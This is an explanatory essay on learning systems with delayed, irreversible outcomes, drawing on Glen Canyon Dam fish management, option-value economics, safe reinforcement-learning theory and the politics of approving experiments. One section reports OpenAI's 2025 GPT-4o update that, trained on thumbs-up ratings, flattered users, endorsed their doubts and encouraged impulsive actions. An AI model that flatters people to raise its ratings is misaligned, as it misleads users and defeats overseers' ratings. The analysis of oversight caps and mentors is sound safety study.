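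A learner could now draw the wrong lesson from the chub count. Chub numbers are high, and scientists at the US Geological Survey's Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center credit warm water with faster growth and more young fish. The water is warm because Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, is low. But warm surface water also carries smallmouth bass, a major threat to chub, through the turbines and lets them breed downstream. The Bureau expects that efforts to control bass would probably fail once they are established. A learner that maximized the chub count over the next few years might therefore favor warm water until bass were established.

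In 2024 and 2025 the operators mixed in cold water from deep in the reservoir to stop the bass from spawning. This water bypasses the turbines, and replacing the lost power cost $19 million in the first year. In the second year the operators shortened the releases and cooled less of the river, and the replacement power cost $6.5 million. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026) reports no sign of young bass from either year, though its May 2026 minutes were written by an AI and may contain errors. The result fits the theory that colder water prevents spawning, but it isn't conclusive because crews also removed bass and reworked a warm backwater where nonnative fish could breed.

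The Associated Press (2026) reported in August that officials would not release cold water this year because of concerns about hydropower. The river had reached about 69 degrees Fahrenheit, well above the threshold of 60. Planners had expected the releases to cost 24 to 25 million dollars. That cost would have been immediate, while any harm to chub from withholding the water may take years to appear. If fish counts continue, this year can be compared with the two years when the river was cooled.

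The operators have not run a flood since 2023 either. In spring 2025, planners advised against one because of the work on the backwater, according to the August edition of the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025). That fall the river again had enough sand. Planners proposed a flood of 40,000 cubic feet per second for 22 hours, then changed this to 33,000 for 27 hours because two generating units were out of service (December *LTEMP Experiments Update*, 2025). The Bureau of Reclamation (2025) attributed the flood's cancellation to operational constraints and a government shutdown.

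For June 2026, planners considered a 12-hour flood of 32,400 cubic feet per second. Some valued the chance to learn what a small flood could do, while others worried about running it during the cold-water experiment. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided against releases for ecology and recreation, although conditions met the scientific thresholds. After nine floods in thirty years, managers know how to build a sandbar, but they know much less about what a regular program of floods would do for the fish, and the long gaps between floods make it harder to find out.

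### A chatbot and its quick ratings

A chatbot can get a rating seconds after it answers, but it may take much longer to find out whether the answer helped the user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the main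 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In tests before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but nobody on the testing team had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

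Under Prentice's condition, a thumbs-up is a valid surrogate for benefit to the user only if equally rated answers help the user equally, whichever version of the model wrote them. Flattery violates this condition because it can raise the rating without helping the user. The user trial could not expose the problem because it relied partly on the same ratings used in training. The expert testers were the only independent check, and OpenAI had no rule under which their doubts could stop a release.

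OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours and could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice. In a first, shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that confirms their mistakes, so long-term satisfaction is still a surrogate for whether the model helps them.

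GPT-4o learned in batches. OpenAI gathered ratings, trained a new version, tested it and released it to everyone, one of five major updates in about a year. Working in batches gave the company a chance to catch the problem before release. It failed to, but it was able to go back to an earlier version. A model that adjusted itself after every rating might have reached the same behavior through thousands of tiny changes, with no single release to investigate.

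OpenAI also noticed quickly because anyone could see the flattery in the responses. If the update had instead slowly made some of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week worse at making their own decisions, two days of monitoring would not have detected it.

### What an overseer can limit

The simplest protection is to cap the number of decisions awaiting results. An overseer could allow at most 50 pending departures from a tested rule across all sites, which permits about 12 a year if results take four years. Once the learner reaches the cap, it has to follow the tested rule until more results come in. Where some actions can do more damage than others, the cap should apply to the total possible loss from pending decisions. A cap slows learning, but by much less than it seems to, because acting faster doesn't make results arrive sooner.

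An overseer can also slow the updates without slowing the actions. A learner that acts weekly and changes its policy weekly will use 208 policies in the four years before the first result, each for a single week. If it changes its policy once a year, it will use only four, and each will have a year of results. Gazi and colleagues point out that the current learner can stay in use during the analysis between versions. Slower updates keep a bad policy in use for longer, so the overseer has to be able to stop the learner in much less time than passes between updates.

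Someone then has to reserve a check on the late outcome. Suppose the owner of 12 dams keeps three on the old rule for four springs while the learner runs the other nine. If the rivers are independent and the noise is as assumed earlier, the final counts could reveal a gain of about 39 percent or more. An even split would lower this threshold only to 33 percent, so keeping three dams on the old rule provides most of the information that an even split would. The check should use a measure the learner isn't rewarded for raising, and the parties should choose it before they start. At Glen Canyon, staff planned to begin reviewing the program's measures in late 2020 and reported the measures complete in August 2025.

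Funding for monitoring has to last for the whole period of operation plus the delay. If the dam's learner runs for six years, its last count arrives in the tenth year, when the contract and budget have ended and the staff who understood the trial may have left. The Glen Canyon program lost about 15 percent of its funding in fiscal year 2026, and its planners had to prepare for further cuts of 5 or 10 percent. They wanted to protect fieldwork, work on endangered species and experienced staff. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Work Group (TWG) Meeting Summary* (2026), no plan at those budgets could fully protect more than one of the three.

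The program's budget group advised that the money set aside for experiments should fund monitoring of the threat that bass pose to chub, even if there is no experimental release in 2027. This advice would suit any slow system. Withholding cold water is also an action whose results arrive late, and judging it takes the same years of fish counts as judging a release.

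## Handling actions that cannot be undone

If the Bureau of Reclamation is right about smallmouth bass, cooling the Colorado River after they become established would not get rid of them. The bass could remain even after a learner recognized its mistake and completely changed its policy.

### Degrees of reversibility

The effects of some actions fade soon after the action ends. Other actions cause damage that people can repair with money or effort, and some cause damage that nobody can repair soon enough or with a reasonable amount of either.

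| | Dam | Walking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing next spring's release | Changing the wording of a prompt |
| Reversible at a cost | Drawing down a reservoir that takes two winters to refill | Sending so many prompts that people mute them |
| Irreversible | Letting a foreign predator spread upstream | Passing someone's health records to an advertiser |

The boundaries between these classes aren't sharp. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a forest that grows back after farmers clear it. The new forest may look like the old one but have different ecological features, so whether the clearing was reversible depends on what people valued about the forest. Spending can be irreversible too. If a country builds a fishing fleet and the fish then disappear, it can't easily put the boats to another use.

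Delay can make a reversible action irreversible. Suppose a harmful pattern of water releases would leave the dam's fish unable to recover after three springs. The owner could stop it at any time, but won't get the first fish count until the fifth year. An action is reversible in practice only if the harm can be noticed and undone before it becomes permanent.

### Thresholds

In some systems, removing the cause of a change does not reverse it. Suppose a shallow lake stays clear until the phosphorus flowing into it exceeds 100 tons a year. Algae then cloud the water, and the plants that held the mud in place die for lack of light. Without plants, the wind keeps stirring up mud, so the lake doesn't clear until the inflow falls below 60 tons. At 80 tons it can be clear or murky, depending on its history. Ecologists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*.

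A learner could raise the inflow from 70 to 90 tons and lower it again fifty times, and the lake would stay clear. The learner could infer from its log that changes in inflow are harmless, but at 101 tons the lake would turn murky, and going back to 90 would not clear it. Moving in small steps helps only if something measurable changes before the threshold and the learner waits long enough after each step to see it.

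Compromises can also fail when a system responds only past a threshold. Walters worries that administrators will assume species respond gradually as a river's flow is restored. Below Libby Dam, for example, a modest spring flood might be large enough to spoil the spawning of rainbow trout but too small for white sturgeon to spawn. A learner that tried only modest floods could conclude that floods harm trout and do nothing for sturgeon, although a larger flood might have helped the sturgeon.

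### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that standard cost-benefit analysis can give the wrong answer when an action is irreversible and better information will arrive later, because it omits what economists now call *quasi-option value*. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines this as the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it won't.

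Suppose the dam's owner also controls barriers that keep the native fish out of ten tributaries. Opening the barriers would give the fish more spawning grounds, worth 10 million dollars. But there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign predator can get through the openings too. If it can, it will spread for good, and the owner will lose 60 million. Biologists could find out within a year by testing the predator in a tank. The owner values a benefit that arrives a year later at 95 percent of the same benefit today. In millions of dollars, the choices are worth

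- opening now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3
- waiting a year and learning the truth: 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55
- waiting a year and learning nothing: 0.95 × 3 = 2.85

The quasi-option value is 8.55 − 2.85 = 5.70. Waiting for the test is worth almost three times as much as opening the barriers at once, because the owner can leave them closed if the test shows that the predator can pass. The usual comparison favors opening them at once, because 3 is more than zero.

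Without the tank test, the owner would open the barriers now, which is worth 3 million. The most the owner should pay today for the test is therefore 8.55 − 3 = 5.55 million, slightly less than the quasi-option value. In this example, that amount is also the *Dixit-Pindyck option value*, a measure from the study of business investment. Traeger shows that people who confuse the two measures can make the wrong decision. If the possible loss were only 10 million, opening now would be worth 8 million and the quasi-option value would be 0.95 million. Someone who compared those two numbers would open the barriers, even though waiting for the test would be worth more, at 8.55 million.

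With the original numbers, the owner could wait up to 21 years for a conclusive answer and still do better than by opening the barriers now. A free test that took a year would be worth waiting for even if it had only a 3 percent chance of settling the question.

That depends on the action being irreversible. Suppose instead that the owner would notice any predators within a year, close the barriers and remove all the predators. Let R be the total loss in that case, in millions, including the damage done before the predators are removed. Opening now would be worth 9 − 0.1R million, which is more than 8.55 million if R is below 4.5. An overseer could use this kind of calculation to decide when a learner may act first and correct itself later.

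Waiting also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty, and that delay can itself do irreversible harm, as when the climate keeps warming while governments study it. If the year of testing would reduce the value of the native fish's future by more than $5.55 million, the owner should open the barriers now.

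There is limited evidence on how much quasi-option value affects real decisions. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, the implied cost of committing immediately instead of learning for another year was more than 75 percent of the average amount people would pay.

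*A comparison of adaptive management and real options approaches for environmental decisions* (Chadès, Tarnopolskaya and colleagues) explains that adaptive management and the economic analysis of options developed separately, although they rest on the same mathematics. Adaptive managers mainly try to reduce uncertainty about how a system works, while options analysts estimate the value of being free to respond as uncertainty unfolds. An overseer needs both approaches, because an intervention that reduces uncertainty can also remove the freedom to respond later.

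### When only acting gives the answer

The tank test provides information without anyone opening a barrier. If opening one were the only way to find out, waiting would be worth 2.85 million and acting now 3 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call learning that depends on acting "dependent learning" and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. In their example, an oil company has to drill offshore to find out how much oil is there. But they argue that resolving uncertainty about environmental harm usually requires separate research, which can go ahead without the development.

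An ordinary learner treats all learning as dependent on acting, because it can discover the effect of an action only by taking it. Unless someone gives it the option of requesting a study, it can't compare opening a barrier with testing a predator in a tank. So before any irreversible probe, a person has to ask whether research could answer the question instead.

If it can't, a small trial may help. Suppose the owner opens one of the ten barriers, which gains 1 million dollars or loses 6 million. If the owner learns which within a year and any harm stays in that tributary, the trial is worth 8.0 million, including the option to open the other nine. That is nearly as good as the tank test. But if a predator that enters one tributary can reach them all, the trial risks the full 60 million. It is then worth only 2.6 million, which is less than opening every barrier at once, even though the owner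 still learns whether opening them is safe.

A trial can also be too small to be informative. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that felling a few trees reveals little about whether clearing a forest would drive a species extinct. In their model, the chance of getting an answer rises with the amount of development. They also find that allowing a partial trial can lead to more preservation, because a decision-maker who would otherwise have developed everything may develop only part. The proposed pilot on the Fraser River was also too small to be informative. If an effect appears only at full scale and is irreversible, scaling back after discovering it will not undo it.

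### Reversible substitutes

Walters considers irreversible treatments the hardest case for experimental management, harder than having only one river to work with. Managers of a single river can compare one year with another. But they can't compare an irreversible treatment with anything that comes later on the same river, and they have to predict its effects with a model. He therefore advises them to look for a reversible treatment that at least partly imitates the irreversible one.

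His example is the plan to coordinate refueling at the Hudson River's nuclear plants before anyone commits to cooling towers. If more young fish survived in the years when the plants killed fewer larvae, that would be evidence for building the towers. If not, the plants could return to their old schedules. If the towers were built and didn't help the fish, the billion dollars spent on them could not be recovered.

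Walters argues that a power company should prefer this experiment if there is even a 10 percent chance that a court or legislature will force a massive change. A 10 percent chance of a billion-dollar expense has an expected cost of 100 million, which would pay for a 5-million-a-year experiment for 20 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the experiment's value, because the experiment might show that the towers are needed. If it cut the chance of having to build them from 10 to 5 percent, it would save an expected 50 million. Walters acknowledges that a company has no simple, objective way to estimate such odds.

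A substitute tests only the parts of the treatment that it imitates. Alternating refueling schedules could show what a single year with fewer deaths does for young fish, but not a benefit that builds up over many consecutive years. At the dam, the owner could truck native fish past a barrier to see whether they spawn in the tributary. That would test the benefit of opening the barrier without letting in the predator, but it wouldn't show whether the predator can get through.

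### Exploring everything

A small risk becomes a large one if a learner takes it often. Suppose each probe has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in 100 probes is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If learners at 12 dams each made one probe a week, they would complete 100 probes in about two months, almost four years before the first fish count.

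If each probe carries an independent risk of disaster, that risk has to be about 0.05 percent to keep the total over 100 probes below 5 percent. A dam's safety record can't show that the risk is that low, because 95 percent confidence would require more than 5,800 probes without a disaster. The total would be smaller if the probes shared a single source of danger. For example, if there were a 1 percent chance that the river is of a kind that any high release would ruin, the total risk from 100 high releases would also be 1 percent. An overseer therefore needs to know why a probe might be dangerous as well as how likely the danger is.

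A learner that knows nothing about its surroundings can't guarantee a good result by trial and error when mistakes can be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. The learner can't safely try an action, which might lead to Hell, or ignore it, which might lead to Heaven, and its first choice permanently determines its reward.

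Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible actions by assuming that a learner can recover from any mistake, or that someone periodically resets it. Another approach judges a learner only by how well it does from its current position, so a learner permanently stuck in a bad state counts as a success because no action available to it is any better.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even the weak standard of asymptotic optimality has severe consequences. A learner is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, it eventually acts about as well as possible from its current situation. The proof also relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no course of action in the learner's actual environment brings nearly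 the largest possible reward forever.

Their proof begins with a learner that has stopped trying some course of action. The learner could be in a world that matches everything it has seen so far, but where one more try would bring the largest reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, it has to try again. The same argument applies after every further try, so the learner has to keep trying every course of action forever, in every situation that keeps recurring.

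If one course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the learner, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The learner can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction at some point becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues call such a learner incapacitated, because an advanced agent that cannot even destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They prove that, with probability 1, the learner is either destroyed or incapacitated. They also prove a slightly weaker version of this theorem for learners that become optimal only on average over time.

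The theorem applies to any event, not just the learner's destruction, so it also covers the extinction of the native fish at the dam. An asymptotically optimal learner would eventually either cause the extinction or lose any real chance of causing it. The second outcome may be what an overseer needs. Mechanical stops on the gates would prevent the learner from making some releases, and at a dam this restriction might matter very little.

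The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and most learners in use don't meet its conditions. Their designers rule out many imaginable worlds in advance, and many learners stop exploring long before they have tried everything. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a learner that weighs possible worlds by their probability gains from trying an unknown action at the start. If the action fails at step 100, trying it again is no longer worth the reward the learner would give up. This learner isn't asymptotically optimal, because it could miss a reward that begins later. The theorem is a strong argument against requiring a learner to eventually find the best policy in whatever environment it is in, but it doesn't show that all exploration is reckless.

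### Asking a mentor

A learner can also explore by asking a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can tell it what to do in unfamiliar situations. In Heaven or Hell, a mentor who knows which action leads to heaven solves the problem with one answer. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor choose its actions whenever the agent expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero. But Mentee is an idealized design that has to weigh every computable environment.

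Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that access to a mentor is not enough in general. In the worst case, even with a mentor who could always avoid disaster, a learner that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause one. They also prove that a learner can avoid disaster nearly as well as the mentor, with ever rarer questions, if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and knowledge transfers between similar situations. Their second condition requires that

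|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, μ is the chance that an action avoids disaster, and L is a constant. In words, if s and s′ are similar, the mentor's action for s′ must be almost as safe in s as the mentor's action for s.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result from avoiding disaster to earning reward. Their learner records each unfamiliar situation in which it asked for help and what the mentor did there. In a new situation, it works out which action it would take, then finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If the match is close enough, the learner acts. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. It also asks occasionally in familiar situations to improve its predictions. As runs get longer, both its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and the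 share of decisions on which it asks approach zero.

The share of decisions on which the learner asks questions can take a very long time to fall. Over T decisions, the guaranteed limit on that share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit falls to a tenth after 10,000 decisions if n is 1, and after a trillion if n is 5. At one decision a week, 10,000 decisions take 192 years. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real learner might need to ask much less, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with old records would help. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are.

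Thresholds make that judgment harder. In the lake example, inflows of 99 and 101 tons look nearly identical, but one is safe and the other is ruinous. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1-millimeter spot is dangerous. They answer that the two spots would not count as similar in a better description of the situation. But building that description for the lake would require knowing roughly where the threshold is, which may be what the learner was supposed to find out.

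In this theory the learner never observes its rewards and learns only from the mentor, so delayed results don't slow it down. They do limit the mentor's experience. A surgeon may have seen the results of thousands of operations, but someone who has managed the dam for 30 years has seen only 26 fish counts, perhaps all after normal releases. If asked about a high release in a warm, dry spring, this person may answer confidently without any evidence.

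The guarantee only compares the learner with the mentor, so it holds even if the mentor isn't optimal. But it protects the river only as far as the mentor understands the river. If the mentor would open the barriers and let in the predator, the learner can do the same and still satisfy the guarantee. A learner whose mentor always makes normal releases out of caution will copy that habit and may never find out whether high releases help.

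Asking mentors what they would do is safer than asking them to veto the learner's bad ideas. Cohen and colleagues think that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize them as dangerous. A manager who would never think of a certain schedule of releases might approve it if a learner proposed it. Mentors should also be able to answer that they don't know. The learner would then use a *fallback policy*, a simple, tested rule such as the normal release.

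### Penalizing side effects

Designers can also discourage irreversible actions without relying on a mentor, by subtracting a penalty from the learner's reward. The simplest penalty depends on whether the learner can still return to a chosen baseline, such as the state the system would be in if the learner had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that any irreversible action then brings the maximum penalty of 1, however small its effect, so after one trivial irreversible action the penalty gives the learner no further reason to avoid a serious one.

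The paper's alternative, *relative reachability*, averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, compared with the baseline. Suppose a designer describes the dam by 50 reservoir levels and whether the native fish is present, which gives 100 possible states. If silt permanently removed ten levels, 20 states would become unreachable, for a penalty of 0.2. If the fish went extinct, 50 would become unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The simple method would give each outcome a penalty of 1.

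These numbers depend on how the designer described the river. If the description leaves out the fish, extinction brings no penalty. The method also counts all states equally unless someone assigns them weights, and it counts good irreversible changes, such as wiping out a parasite, as losses. Because it compares the learner with a baseline of doing nothing, the learner gets no penalty for letting the fish die out if they would have died out under normal releases anyway.

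Other methods try to learn from experience which changes are reversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes earlier work that trains a second policy to return the system to its starting state. When that policy is predicted to fail, the main policy has probably done something irreversible. The paper's own method learns a quantity that tends to rise when the system changes in ways that are hard to reverse, and penalizes actions that raise it.

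In a simulator, such methods could help an overseer find dangerous actions that nobody had listed. On a real river, though, a learner would need examples of predators arriving to learn from experience that their arrival is irreversible, and its simulator may not contain any. A large enough expected reward can also outweigh a penalty. If the owner never wants the learner to open the barriers, leaving their controls disconnected from the learner is safer than relying on a penalty.

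## Getting permission to probe, and knowing when to refuse it

Someone has to approve a probe, so even one that is reversible, affordable and well designed may never take place. Most attempts at adaptive management ended before approval. Online services have the opposite problem, since an engineer can change what hundreds of thousands of people see without asking them.

### Why officials say no

Agency staff often present a policy as certain to work. Walters found that they expect to lose credibility with politicians and other agencies if they admit doubt. Fishery scientists, for example, report estimates of fish stocks with more confidence than their data justify because they fear that if they gave a wide range, the industry would press managers to use the top of it. Walters agreed that this pressure exists but thought it was becoming less common as agencies adopted precautionary rules.

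Researchers can also benefit from the status quo. An experiment on a whole river directly measures how fish respond to a change in flow, which could make many studies of individual processes unnecessary for management. Walters complains that for every relationship that is hard to measure, some scientist will offer to measure it for enough money, and administrators can't tell which offers are wishful thinking until several projects have failed. He would rather recruit these scientists than fight them, by having them help build the model and then use the experiment for their own studies.

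Delay is often the rational choice for the official in charge. A decision to experiment brings immediate complaints from whoever loses fish or power, and possible embarrassment later. The official risks little by delaying, because calling for more research always sounds responsible and some ecological problems do correct themselves. Even a short delay may leave the decision to a successor. Suppose officials at the dam have a one-in-five chance of leaving their job each year. Whoever approves the eight-year trial of high releases then has about a 9 percent chance of still being in the job in year 12, when the last count arrives.

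Johnson and Pine add that institutions select people as well as constrain them. If an agency promotes staff for following procedure and avoiding conflict, after some years its leaders will be good at both and poorly suited to running experiments. Elections, lawsuits and news coverage can also suddenly change how much risk is acceptable, and officials may then drop rules they had agreed on.

Johnson and Pine see this danger in the dispute over smallmouth bass below Glen Canyon Dam. Agencies under pressure to act quickly and defensibly may ask scientists for a single authoritative forecast of how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it. Nobody can honestly provide one, but officials who have such a forecast can blame the scientists if it proves wrong. If they publish several competing hypotheses instead, they have to take responsibility for choosing among them.

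### Telling self-interest from a fair objection

An objection can be self-interested and still be fair. Walters cites a proposal to release fewer hatchery salmon off British Columbia to test whether crowding was killing the fish. The experiment could have cost commercial and sport fishers between 10 and 100 million dollars a year, and they had every right to ask why they should pay for it. Lee warns that conservation experiments usually change how people earn a living, and that those people are often poor and badly represented in official decisions.

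Asking what an objection is about is more useful than asking who gains from it. Johnson and Pine separate disputes over what an action will do from disputes over how much the results matter. If anglers predict that a high release will wash away trout eggs, managers can add that prediction to the rival models and count the eggs. If the anglers value trout more than native fish, counting eggs won't settle the dispute, and the parties have to negotiate. An overseer can also ask objectors what evidence or design change would satisfy them. Someone concerned about the eggs can usually answer, while someone who only wants to delay will tend to ask for more study without saying of what.

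Some people will also work around any process. On the Missouri River, Congress authorized a committee of federal, state, tribal and private representatives to advise on recovering endangered species. Independent scientific review built enough trust to advance its recommendations for adaptive management, but some participants lobbied outside the committee to restrict what the program could do.

### Killing trout in the Grand Canyon

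Between 2003 and 2006, crews on the Colorado River stunned fish with electric current near the mouth of the Little Colorado, where most of the humpback chub live, and killed the rainbow trout they caught. Coggins, Yard and Pine (2011), in *Nonnative Fish Control in the Colorado River in Grand Canyon, Arizona*, estimate that trout in that stretch fell from about 6,400 to about 600 in three years. But trout also declined in a control stretch where crews removed none, and the river warmed in the same period, so it was unclear how much the killing had helped the chub.

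The Pueblo of Zuni opposed killing thousands of fish in the Grand Canyon without sufficient need. The Zuni hold the canyon sacred and trace their emergence into this world to it, and their tradition treats fish and other water creatures as kin. Other tribes shared the concern. The agencies had tried to use the dead fish as fertilizer for the Hualapai Tribe's gardens, but the Zuni still objected.

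In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation canceled two trout removal trips. It then took part in a formal comparison that scored the alternatives on tribal values as well as chub numbers and cost. Under its 2012 decision, crews would remove trout only if fish numbers crossed set thresholds. Where practical, they would move the trout alive to stock other waters.

More data on chub could not have shown that the killing was acceptable to the Zuni, but part of their objection was factual. They questioned whether the killing was necessary, and the control stretch showed that they were right to ask. By the same standard, the cold-water releases against smallmouth bass have an advantage over netting or poisoning, because they are meant to prevent spawning rather than kill adult fish.

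### Opening closed reefs in Australia

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, a federal agency, had banned fishing on some reefs and allowed it on others. By the late 1980s it still did not know how much the bans helped. It couldn't find out by comparing the two groups, because nobody had counted the fish before the closures. The closed reefs might have had more fish to begin with, or might have been fished so little that nobody objected to closing them.

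The authority commissioned a design from Walters and Sainsbury (1990), in *Design of a Large Scale Experiment for Measuring Effects of Fishing*. They proposed at least eight clusters of reefs and ten or more years of work on both trawling and line fishing, at 0.71 to 2.1 million dollars a year. The version that went ahead covered only line fishing, on 24 reefs in four clusters spread over about half the length of the Great Barrier Reef. Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, describe the plan for each cluster of six:

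| Reefs | Status before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Closed for 10 to 12 years | Stay closed, as controls |
| Two | Closed for 10 to 12 years | Open to fishing for one year, then close again |
| Two | Open | Encourage heavy fishing for one year, then close for five |

In each treated pair, one reef would start in 1997 and the other in 1998, so that a single unusual year could not spoil the whole experiment.

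Some fishers opposed the plan because it closed reefs they used, and some conservation groups opposed it because it opened reefs that had been protected. According to Walters, environmental groups argued that the authority should close more reefs and study fishing with computer models. The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Takes Barriers Off World's Greatest Reef* quotes a member of the Wildlife Preservation Society who thought the fisheries were already close to collapse and that opening a closed reef should be "an act of last resort." A model could not have replaced the experiment because it would have needed numbers that nobody had. But the fear of harm was reasonable, because the experiment was meant to deplete the newly opened reefs.

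The researchers spent 1995 and 1996 asking for permission. They sent out more than 4,000 pamphlets with maps of the candidate reefs and a questionnaire, held public meetings and went through a nationally advertised review. They also made concessions, compressing the treatments from four years to two and dropping a plan to pay people to fish harder. By the end, the main commercial and recreational fishing organizations and two conservation bodies supported the experiment. The zoning plans were law, so Parliament had to amend them, which it did in November 1996, eight years after the first research proposal. Davies (2013), in *Adaptive Management in the GBR*, adds that approval for the second round of openings depended on an independent review of the first.

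Cyclone Justin, about 1,000 kilometers across, disrupted the first round when it arrived in March 1997, just as the first reefs were due to open. Catch rates then changed over wide areas, and Davies says the storm's effect overwhelmed that of the fishing. The international review panel still recommended finishing the experiment, and the second set of reefs opened in March 1999, a year late.

By 2000 the results were clear in the south. Coral trout, the main catch, declined on control reefs too, but they declined more on the reefs opened to fishing. After a single year of fishing, some reefs that had been closed for a decade were indistinguishable from reefs people had always fished. That is much better evidence that closures protect fish than a comparison of open and closed reefs. Around Lizard Island in the north, the openings had no detectable effect, probably because few boats work there.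 Mapstone and colleagues note that if they had studied only that region, they might have concluded that closures don't work.

The attempt to increase fishing on reefs that were already open mostly failed because fishers wouldn't spend extra days on depleted reefs to improve the experiment. The researchers had given up payments that might have persuaded the fishers. This was one of the concessions that helped win approval, but it also weakened the experiment.

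The opponents were right that opening the reefs would do harm. On some of the eight, a year of fishing undid much of the gains from a decade of protection, although there were early signs of recovery after they closed again. The experiment also gave conservationists their strongest evidence for the closures they wanted. Davies reports that it led to new size limits and to modeling in which the benefits of closures for coral trout leveled off once about 30 percent of the reef was closed. He also thinks a similar proposal would be "practically impossible now."

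### What has won approval

In the successful cases, somebody kept pushing for years. Davies credits champions inside the marine park authority, along with a research center that had long-term funding and put fishers and other users on its board. Johnson and Pine describe the typical champion as persistent, trusted and technically literate rather than charismatic. They want agencies to create a permanent post for such a person, whom they call a decision analyst. They would rather not leave the job to researchers who want their own work to influence policy, because those researchers often present advocacy as analysis. The evidence for champions comes mostly from people who were champions themselves. Persistence is also not enough, since Walters pressed for experiments for decades and most of his planning exercises came to nothing.

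It also helps to compare the risks of an experiment with those of the present policy. Walters points out that the usual policy often gives sensitive species very uncertain protection. Suppose the dam's fish have a 20 percent chance of dying out under normal releases. A trial that adds one percentage point to that risk sounds much less reckless to people who know this than to people who think the present risk is zero. According to Lee, Keith Sainsbury made a similar case in monetary terms when he calculated that one set of experiments on a declining fishery off northwest Australia could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The experiments went ahead, supported one of his four hypotheses and led to changes in the regulations after about a decade. Lee cautions that such a calculation persuades people only when they already agree on what to count.

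Officials are also more willing to approve a trial that doesn't commit them to anything afterward. The Australian reefs opened for one year and then closed, and the second round required a new decision. Walters observes that the pressure to experiment comes largely from courts and legislatures rather than from the agencies that have the knowledge. Lawsuits can also stop experiments, however. The council that plans for salmon in the Columbia River basin adopted adaptive management in 1984, but litigation over endangered species diverted the effort in 1990, before most of the experiments had begun.

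Taking part in an experiment may change people's minds more than hearing its results. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters comments on a study that manipulated fish populations in 24 lakes. Anglers who helped manage the experiment retained more ecological knowledge and were more likely to revise their beliefs about stocking lakes with fish. This suggests that people who help run a trial are more likely to accept an unwelcome answer, though it does not show that participation wins approval.

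### "Adaptive" as a way to postpone

Some critics worry more about agencies that agree to experiments too readily than about resistance to them. The law professor Holly Doremus, in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, warns that adaptive management can give an agency an excuse to delay politically controversial limits on economic activity. Lee has seen embattled managers use it to deflect criticism, and others use "adaptive" as a fashionable label for ordinary planning.

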